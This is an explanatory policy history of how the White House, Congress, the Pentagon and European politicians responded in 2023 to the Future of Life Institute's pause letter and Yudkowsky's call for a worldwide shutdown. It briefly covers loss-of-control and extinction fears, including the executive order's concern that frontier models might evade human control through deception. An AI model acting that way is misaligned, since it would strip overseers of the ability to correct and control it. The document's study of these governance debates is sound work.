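# How policymakers received the 2023 calls to pause or shut down frontier AI

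## What did the pause letter and the Time op-ed ask governments to do?

On 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The same day, Time ran an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades working on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He wanted governments to halt such training worldwide and indefinitely, and to be ready to defend the halt with military force.

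Both demands concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. The institute wanted a pause, a temporary stop to training above some level of capability or computing power. Yudkowsky wanted a shutdown, an indefinite halt that states enforce internationally. Either one is called a moratorium when a government imposes it. Politicians in the United States, the European Union and Britain have been responding to the two texts, directly or indirectly, ever since. People still disagree about whether the texts widened what governments were willing to discuss or mostly damaged the standing of the people who wrote and backed them.

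### The months before

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by training on enormous quantities of text. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and built its technology into the search engine Bing. Google had held back its own language models over ethical concerns, Wired (2023) reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, but now rushed out a competitor called Bard. On 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI launched GPT-4, which did well on many academic tests but still made many trivial mistakes.

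*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the state of AI regulation on the day the letter came out. The United States had no federal AI regulation. NIST, its standards agency, had published a risk management framework, and the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but neither was binding. Legislators in at least 17 American states had introduced AI bills in 2022, and four states had enacted some. The European Union expected to finish its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are, before the end of the year. Britain published a white paper on AI regulation the same day as the letter. The federal documents and the EU draft dealt mainly with how organisations sell and use AI systems. They did not limit how powerful a model a company could train, which was the subject of both the letter and the op-ed.

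### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories had no part in the drafting. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), opens with worries ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". The demands that follow are less precise than the press coverage made them sound.

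In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", but it did not say how to measure power. Kahn (2023) pointed this out the same day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later the institute suggested a proxy, the total computation used in a training run, which is the months-long process in which thousands of specialised chips produce a model. A pause could then cover every run above some amount. The institute did not name an amount, and it would have struggled to base one on GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power that model took. An early version of the letter also described GPT-5 as already in training. A spokesperson for OpenAI, the leading developer, told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text leaves the claim out.

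The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The letter also asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". These conditions made the demand more than an appeal to conscience, since each company had reason to fear that the others would carry on in secret. But the letter gave no method of verification, as both Kahn and Wired noted.

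The Future of Life Institute's letter said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" only if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. That sentence is the institute's only request for governments to stop anything, and it does not specify which governments should act, under what legal powers, or how long they should wait for the companies. As precedents, the institute cited human cloning, the genetic modification of human embryos and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Its FAQ also cited the scientists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar in 1975 to write safety rules.

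Policymakers got a longer list of things to do alongside the pause. The Future of Life Institute wanted:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and similar techniques, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
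- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption to come.

None of these depends on a pause. A legislator could reject the moratorium outright and still take up most of the list.

### The policy paper of 12 April

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a separate document for officials that it offered "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It turns most of the letter's list into seven recommendations and drops the item about economic and political disruption.

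Under the recommendations, accredited third parties would have to audit and certify high-risk systems, including powerful general-purpose ones, before anyone deployed them. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, even without proof of negligence. National agencies would set a threshold for which advanced systems fall under their oversight, following a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. Any national AI laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its resources on technical safety. The remaining proposals cover leaked models, labels for AI-generated content, and disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot.

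The recommendation on computing power matters most here because it supplies some of the mechanisms that the letter lacked. The Future of Life Institute argued that computing power is easier to govern than talent, data or algorithms because officials can measure it and only a few firms make the advanced chips. It recommended that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Governments would also monitor data centres, require chip suppliers and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and regulate the chips so that their built-in software could alert officials to an unauthorised training run. This amounts to a licensing system that could block a particular run, but none of the seven recommendations is a moratorium.

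In the same paper, a researcher at Epoch, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computing power as the next closest model. If that was right, a limit set at GPT-4's level would have left OpenAI with its existing lead while its rivals caught up to that level.

The institute also changed slightly how it described its demand. In the letter, it asked for a pause of "at least" six months. In the policy paper, it described a pause that lasts until laboratories have protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Read literally, that pause has a condition for ending but no time limit. In the paper's conclusion, the institute returned to the six-month window, conceded that governments might not manage everything within it, and argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still".

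### The Time op-ed

Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. In Time he called the six-month pause an improvement on the margin and said he respected the people who had signed, but he disagreed about the danger. He worried less about systems that compete with humans than about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. He expected that if anyone built it under anything like the conditions of the time, everyone on Earth would die. The possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people is called extinction risk. Most people who use the term treat extinction as a possibility to make less likely, whereas Yudkowsky treated it as the default outcome.

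Yudkowsky's case against a six-month limit rests on two further premises. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He also thought that nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. If both premises are right, a six-month pause is close to irrelevant, but if either is wrong, there is much less reason to go beyond what the letter asked for.

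The Time op-ed calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. (Yudkowsky considered exempting AI that works only on biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.) Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train the most powerful models. They would cap the computing power that anyone may use for a training run and lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They would also track every GPU sold and sign multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. The falling cap goes much further than the letter's request, which would have left GPT-4 and less powerful models alone. Under the op-ed's cap, training that was legal in one year could become illegal a few years later.

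The Time op-ed became famous for its passage on enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the op-ed called on other states to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under its proposal, diplomats would also make explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Opponents have quoted the airstrike sentence ever since, sometimes inaccurately.

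Yudkowsky added clarifications on 30 and 31 March, which a later repost of the Time text includes. He said he had called for laws and treaties, which are backed by force as all law is, and that this differs from calling for violence. He also said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons on anyone. He had meant that allies should destroy such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on first use. He conceded to critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, so an alliance that announces it will strike a non-signatory is doing something extraordinary. The nearest precedent he gave was Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor.

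The clarification fits the op-ed, which does not propose a nuclear strike and treats an airstrike as a last resort against a state that defies a ban already in force elsewhere. But readers had reason to think about nuclear war, because Yudkowsky had ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a nuclear exchange. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader also quoted an earlier podcast in which he had imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he had been speaking off the cuff, and he recanted and apologised for the example.

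That exchange took place under Yudkowsky (2026), *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which restates the policy with little change. States would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had mentioned airstrikes because a treaty that nobody means to enforce isn't a real one, and because wars often start when one side fails to make clear what it would fight over. He added that *Time* had given him one day to write the op-ed.

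| | Pause letter | Time op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI laboratories; governments only if the laboratories fail to agree quickly | Governments, through multinational agreements |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date |
| Above what threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no figure | A ceiling on computing power that falls over time, with no figure |
| Exemptions | All other AI research, and systems already in use | None, including for governments and militaries |
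| Means of enforcement | Verification by an unspecified method; a government moratorium as fallback | Closing large GPU clusters, tracking chip sales, airstrikes in the last resort |
| What would end it | Audited safety protocols and confidence that the risks are manageable | No stated condition; by implication, a solution to the safety of superhuman AI, perhaps decades away |

### What the signatories expected

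The pause letter made a modest demand and the Time op-ed an extreme one, on the same day and about the same technology, so two ideas from the study of politics are relevant. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Events and campaigns can move it, so that a proposal that would once have ended a politician's career becomes ordinary to debate. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate wing caused by its extreme wing. It is positive when the moderates look reasonable by comparison and negative when they share the blame for what the radicals demand.

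Neither effect is easy to observe directly, and the release of ChatGPT, months before either text, could also explain any change in the window. When Yudkowsky's own organisation, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), described such a shift, it pointed to developments like that release. Credibility is a bit easier to track, because we can look at whether officials invite a person to brief them, testify or advise.

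Many of the letter's signatories had something like the Overton window in mind, even if they did not use the term. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names at launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio, a Turing Award winner. The institute had to remove forged signatures from the first list, including those of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and of Bill Gates, and Hendrix found an entry for the film character John Wick, with the occupation "massage therapist". The institute's count on the letter's page later reached 31,810. The higher figure that sometimes appears, more than 50,000, comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

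A study by Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students writing for a course, is still the best evidence on why experts signed. They sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The sample was small and self-selected, drawn from experts whom the institute had mostly approached in person, so it is weak evidence about the other thirty thousand signatories. Almost nobody in the group had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

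They said they signed to get attention. Some hoped to make it easier for companies to be cautious, while others had the public or regulators in mind. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, told Struckman and Kupiec that he would be happy with the side effects on public attention "even if the moratorium failed". Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous respondent went much further than the letter, raising, with varying certainty, the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

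The drafters had doubts about whether their proposals would be followed. Two days after the letter's launch, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, asked readers how likely laboratories under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to pause at all. Yudkowsky wrote on 31 March that he did not expect any government to adopt his proposal.

That left the signatories hoping officials would do something short of a pause. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Struckman and Kupiec that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Isola was fairly optimistic about how quickly the Biden administration was moving. "They'll probably mess it up," he said, "but it's better than ignoring it."

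## How did the White House and Congress respond in 2023?

The White House first responded to the two texts on the afternoon of 30 March 2023, the day after they came out. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that part of the exchange was more serious than the laughter people mostly remember.

### The White House briefing

Peter Doocy of Fox News began his questions to White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre with the pause letter. He told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the administration to regulate it, and he asked whether it would.

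Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed several of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. Developers could use its principles and practices to build protections for safety, civil rights and civil liberties into their systems "from start to finish". She had nothing to announce, but said that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a single approach to the risks and opportunities of AI, partly to ensure that AI was developed and deployed with "appropriate prudence and safety foremost in mind".

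Doocy then turned to the Time op-ed, telling Jean-Pierre that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery and later thanked him for the drama. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a process, and added that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns in it. When he asked whether Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously.

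In the clip, Doocy asked about Yudkowsky's op-ed to get a laugh, and the whole room laughed. Jean-Pierre's own answers were more evasive than mocking, and they were nearly the same when she was asked about the letter, which nobody laughed at, so her words don't show that the White House was ridiculing Yudkowsky. She never said whether the administration would support a pause of any length.

The briefing took place on Thursday 30 March. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) puts it on Friday, but the transcript is dated 30 March, and in it Jean-Pierre mentions a presidential trip to Mississippi "tomorrow", which was the Friday. Fox News also reported the briefing as Thursday. Asher also misquoted Jean-Pierre as referring to a "comprehensive blueprint in place". She had spoken of a blueprint from October and, separately, of a process that was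 still running, and only the process left room for new policy.

The blueprint didn't address the letter's main demand. Its five principles cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. A company could follow all five and still train a model far more powerful than GPT-4. When Fox News asked for further comment, Jean-Pierre referred its reporters to the National Security Council, which had not commented on a moratorium more than 24 hours later.

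Biden spoke about AI on 4 April, at a meeting with his science advisers. He mentioned neither the letter nor a pause in the part that reporters heard, according to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023). When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen," and added, "It could be." He said technology companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public", and he compared AI with social media, which he said had harmed young people because it lacked safeguards. He asked Congress to pass a privacy law.

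Biden's answer was more open than his press secretary's, but his standard applied to the release of a product, while the Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories to stop before training a model. The difference matters if a model can be dangerous before its release, because somebody could steal it or its developer could lose control of it. It matters much less for the harms that Biden listed, such as bias and disinformation, which mostly arise once people use a system.

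President Biden met with his advisers in April, and in May he and Vice President Kamala Harris brought in the chief executives of the leading American AI developers to consult them. He described both meetings in June, in *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023).

### Nakasone and the Pentagon

Six hours before Doocy's questions, a House Armed Services subcommittee had discussed the letter at a hearing on cyber operations. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2024), doesn't support a report by MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, that General Paul Nakasone "warned about the negative effects" of a pause. Such a warning would have carried weight because Nakasone ran both U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

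Matt Gaetz, a Republican from Florida, warned about a pause by comparing it to American space policy in the 1990s. He said that President Clinton had feared an arms race in space and the United States had slowed some of its space work, hoping to keep space uncontested, but Russia, China and Iran had carried on. He asked whether America's adversaries would also pause if American technology companies paused AI.

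Nakasone replied that adversaries would keep looking to exploit AI. Gaetz asked whether a pause by American companies might hold back capabilities the country needed. Nakasone said he really hadn't thought about that, called it a matter of policy, and talked about recruiting people with AI skills. Gaetz asked again and got much the same reply.

Nakasone used the word "tenuous", which MeriTalk tied to the pause, a little later, when Gaetz asked who was ahead in AI. He said that, based on his discussions with experts, the United States was ahead, but that its position was tenuous and the country should keep investing. That answer could support an argument against a pause, and Gaetz clearly wanted him to make one, but Nakasone declined.

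John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore on 3 May that he did not advocate a six-month pause. "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?" he said, referring to potential adversaries overseas, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). He also suggested that a worldwide halt would be virtually impossible to implement. He made the same argument against stopping in St. Louis on 24 May, this time about China and Russia, as C4ISRNET reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

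Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also spoke at the Baltimore conference. He said that the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. But he also said that generative AI, which produces text and images, left him "scared to death", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). He worried that people would trust fluent systems that do not reason, before their makers had built in safeguards and before anyone could check their output. This differed from the fear he attributed to Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, of something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He asked the audience to work on ways of detecting when somebody uses generative AI to sway people. The letter calling for the pause had made a similar request, for techniques to tell real content from synthetic.

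### What members of Congress told reporters

Fox News asked members of Congress about the letter on the day it came out and again the next day. Of those it quoted, only Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, supported a pause outright. Mast said Musk was "looking to put the brakes on" and added, "I agree with it".

Two senators favored caution, but neither endorsed a six-month halt in the remarks that Fox News printed. JD Vance, a Republican from Ohio who became vice president in 2025, said that if Musk, Wozniak and others who knew the industry "better than anybody else" were calling for caution, he was inclined to agree with them. Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, spoke of working out the implications of AI before the country imposed "another science experiment" on its children.

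Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, opposed a pause unless China would "show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". Otherwise, he thought, the United States could fall six months to a year behind. He noted that the letter would let laboratories keep improving existing systems during the pause. He called the signatories "really bright people" and said he would like to hear what they hoped to accomplish in six months. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called a halt arbitrary and predicted that unscrupulous companies and foreign competitors would ignore it.

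Other members changed the subject. Victoria Spartz, a Republican from Indiana, said she was less concerned with Musk's opinion than with who owns Americans' data. Marcus Molinaro, a Republican from New York, wanted guardrails that protected privacy and left room for innovation. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, promised a series of hearings on AI.

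Musk comes up often in these answers. Mast agreed with him, Vance deferred to him and Spartz dismissed him, but none of the three mentioned GPT-4 or computing power. The way reporters framed their questions must explain some of this. Still, the answers suggest that early sympathy for a pause was partly sympathy for a famous signatory, and such a position can change without any news about AI.

Lawmakers who knew little about the technology responded in different ways. Vance cited other people's expertise as his reason for caution. Gaetz told Nakasone that he was no expert and was only starting to use AI, but still argued against a pause.

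Most policymakers in Washington did not comment in the days after the pause letter came out. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that the White House and lawmakers generally did not acknowledge the letter until a reporter brought it up. A few days of silence is weak evidence of their views, though, because Congress tends to respond to a new subject by holding hearings, which take weeks to arrange.

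### The Senate Armed Services hearing of 19 April

Three weeks after the letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity met to discuss how AI could improve military operations. Rounds, its senior Republican, used part of his time to ask three witnesses about a pause. Their answers, in the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), were the fullest discussion of the proposal in Congress up to then.

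Rounds was slightly more opposed to a pause than he had been in March, when he did not rule out one that China joined. He now told the witnesses that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead", and that AI would decide all future competition between great powers. He asked them whether anyone could expect other countries to stop, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress worked on policy.

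Jason Matheny answered first. He ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, and had earlier served on the White House's National Security Council. He thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker an international pause agreement that anyone could verify. He also said it was unclear how the United States would use the time, or whether it could use it in a way that let democracies set the norms for AI. He preferred to slow China down through the AI chip export controls that Washington had introduced in October 2022, and to have the United States lead with safeguards that its allies would want to copy.

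Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, wondered what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from an adversary having gained the advantage. China had said generative models must display socialist characteristics, and he didn't want systems built under that rule to become the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable and expected that the United States would lose both its military position and its say over ethics and norms if it paused.

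All three witnesses opposed a pause, but a different panel might well have answered differently. The hearing was about improving the armed forces' use of AI, and two of the witnesses led companies with a commercial interest in that. Sankar asked in his opening statement for at least 5 per cent of the defence budget to go to capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". Nobody on the panel spoke for the signatories, and Rounds gave his own view before asking the witnesses for theirs.

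Matheny's testimony was not clearly for or against a pause. Later in the hearing, Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, asked what kept the witnesses up at night. Matheny said he worried about people using AI to develop cyber and biological weapons for which there were no reliable defences. He thought they would most likely do this with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his view, "the strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed time to fix their cybersecurity, so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models.

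This challenges Rounds's assumption that progress in American laboratories puts the United States further ahead of China. If Chinese spies can copy the results, some of that progress goes to China as well, and a pause used to improve security might protect the American lead. None of the senators took up this point. The transcript notes technical problems at that moment, and the chairman, Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, moved on to the Pentagon's data.

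Matheny also wanted the government to do a good deal that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. He proposed:

- using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models above a certain size;
- making cloud companies that sell to the Pentagon check who all their customers are before those customers train large models;
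- controls inside AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards;
- a licensing regime for powerful models, with guarantees of security before deployment.

The institute had published very similar ideas about computing power and chips a week earlier, in its policy paper of 12 April. Matheny may have drawn on that paper, but given his career, he more likely arrived at the ideas independently. Although he thought that nobody could verify a pause, he was recommending some of the tools a government would need to do so.

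TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S* reported that Matheny argued a pause would also delay work on ethical standards and federal policy, but in the transcript he said only that it was unclear how the country would use the time. The article left out his argument for a pause.

Near the end of the hearing, Schmitt said, "There is not going to be a pause," and that the only choice was whether to lead. But he then asked what regulation could do about the risks. Manchin had already asked the witnesses to send recommendations within 30 to 60 days, so that senators could start on legislation and avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with the internet. Peters, who told the panel he was not "a robot apocalypse guy", worried that AI could cause in less than a decade the kind of disruption that the industrial revolution had spread over 150 years.

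### The Judiciary hearings of 16 May and 25 July

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI on 16 May. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists three witnesses: Altman, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter.

Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, told Marcus that there would be no pause because nobody had the power to enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. Most of the experts whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had said the same about their own signatures. Although Marcus had signed the call for a pause, he did not defend one in front of the senators who might have legislated for it. Altman said that OpenAI was not then training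 GPT-5.

The rest of the letter found some support at the hearing. Senators and witnesses generally agreed that the federal government should regulate AI but disagreed about how and how far, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

Two of the three witnesses at the 25 July hearing had closer ties to the letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted while drafting the letter. The third was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing.

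The institute issued its own statement for the hearing, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023). Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, listed five elements of effective oversight. The first was the "legal and technical mechanisms" for the federal government to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. The others were registration of large computing resources, audits for risk and bias, licences for deploying powerful systems, and clear limits defining which risks are intolerable.

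By July 2023, the laboratories had not paused, and Aguirre wanted Congress to create the power to make them. This was a considerably bigger request of government than the one in March, when a government moratorium was only the fallback. He cited five-to-one public support for a pause. His proposal did not specify when the government should use the power, so a legislator who thought a pause premature could still have voted to create it as a precaution. Congress passed no such law in 2023.

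The senators did discuss the dangers behind the request. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to collect a handful of quotations about existential risk but reports "a surprising amount" of them. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy commended the members and witnesses for discussing the subject substantively. The post's writer and the Center both wanted Congress to take these risks seriously, so they were probably looking for signs that it did. Crowell & Moring, a law firm with less reason to look for such signs, wrote in *The Future is Here* (2023) of "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI. It counted the hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year.

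By the end of July, then, the responses looked roughly like this.

| Response | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a pause | Mast | Agreed with Musk about putting the brakes on |
| Sympathy without endorsement | Vance, Bennet | Wanted caution because leading technologists did |
| Rejection | Rounds, Obernolte, Gaetz, Sherman, Martell | Adversaries or unscrupulous companies would carry on |
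| Dismissal as unrealistic | Schmitt, Booker | No pause was going to happen |
| Deflection | Jean-Pierre, Nakasone, Spartz, Molinaro | Spoke of existing policy, recruitment or privacy |
| Rejection with partial adoption | Matheny, as a witness | Mandatory reporting, licensing and controls on chips, but no pause |

The table leaves out the hundreds of members who said nothing, and it over-represents Republicans and people who work on defence, because Fox News and the Armed Services committees tended to hear from them. The numbers in each row therefore don't mean much. More tellingly, every row concerns the pause letter. None of these people took up Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite worldwide shutdown, even to argue against it, although a reporter had mentioned him in a question at a White House briefing within a day.

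### Executive Order 14110

The process that Jean-Pierre repeatedly mentioned led to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order was the closest the federal government came that year to doing something the letter had asked for.

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested in April. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model that could threaten national security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected training from intruders, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system behave dangerously. They also had to say who held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy. One danger listed in the order's definition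 of these models was that they might evade human control through deception, which is close to the loss of control the letter had warned about.

The rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would take just under twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed. Real training runs use perhaps a third of that speed, so about a month is more realistic. The government would therefore learn about both reportable training runs and the clusters capable of them.

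The general threshold gave officials a number, which the letter had lacked, but it was higher than "more powerful than GPT-4" implied. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold. A company could have trained a model with four times GPT-4's computing power without having to report it under that threshold, whereas the institute wanted no such run to happen at all.

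The order differed more from the letter in what it required of companies that crossed the reporting threshold. They had to file a report but did not need a licence, and nothing in the reporting rules let an official delay or stop the training. The letter had called for outside auditors to check the tests, but the order did not require this. The order did even less on most of the letter's other requests. It asked for guidance on labelling AI-generated content, but it created no new regulator and did not change liability rules, which would have required Congress to act.

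The order adopted part of the letter's list but not its main demand, a pause. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The letter had called for tracking, which the government began seven months later. But the method matches Matheny's testimony much more closely, down to the statute, and Matheny had told the Senate that a verifiable pause was close to impossible. People who wanted to pause AI and people who wanted to outpace China could both see the value of knowing who was training what. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

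## How did European and British politicians respond?

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with their own open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. All twelve were working on the AI Act. Two of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, were the Act's co-rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament and then negotiate the final text with national governments. Most of the others negotiated for their political groups, which ranged from the Greens to the conservative ECR. The twelve members' reply mattered more than the quick comments reporters had collected in Washington, because they were about to help decide what the Act would require of AI companies.

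### The MEPs' letter

The MEPs named the pause letter and its call for a six-month moratorium but did not mention the Time op-ed. They shared some of the Future of Life Institute's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not specify. They agreed with what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, because the institute's main message had been that laboratories should stop training more powerful models. The MEPs replaced it with one that hardly anyone could oppose. The Jerusalem Post quoted the MEPs' phrase as "political action", which is slightly stronger than the original.

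Their main request was for European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a summit where governments could agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They suggested that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and American officials, settle a draft agenda at its next meeting. They asked laboratories for "an ever-increasing sense of responsibility", more work on safety, more openness towards regulators, and continued control over the systems they were building. They also asked other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint. They promised to add rules to the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the large models that companies can adapt to many tasks.

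The MEPs did not ask for a pause of any length, even as a fallback if the laboratories failed to act. The closest they came to asking anyone to slow down was a call for "restraint", which they never defined. They set no limit on computing power and did not say who would check the laboratories' work. They did ask companies to make sure they kept control of their AI, which is odd if loss of control was one of the ideas they found alarmist.

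Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue", Fox News reported. He was treating the pause letter as evidence of how worried experts had become, which a politician can act on without accepting the experts' remedy. The word "another" also suggests that there had been earlier signals. The MEPs' letter begins with the speed of recent progress and the public's new access to powerful AI, and only then turns to the pause letter, so by their own account ChatGPT and its successors had already got their attention.

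Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was delighted with the MEPs' reply and that a key goal had been to bring the conversation about regulation into the mainstream. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he said of the charge of alarmism, according to The Jerusalem Post. He had not given up on a pause, but he could count the reply as a success without one. Ten days later, in a discussion whose transcript the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published as *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, he said some people had misread the letter as a call to stop everything, when it asked only for six months without "the very, very, very riskiest stuff".

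### What the Commission and national politicians said

Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, spoke at the Atlantic Council in Washington on 31 March, two days after the letter came out. Fouriezos (2023), in *European Commission's Margrethe Vestager*, reports that she commended the letter as a sign that society was taking concerns about AI seriously. But she thought a pause would be "difficult to achieve" and perhaps the wrong course anyway, "because, as we speak, they're coding in China". She wanted governments to agree on a direction and guardrails.

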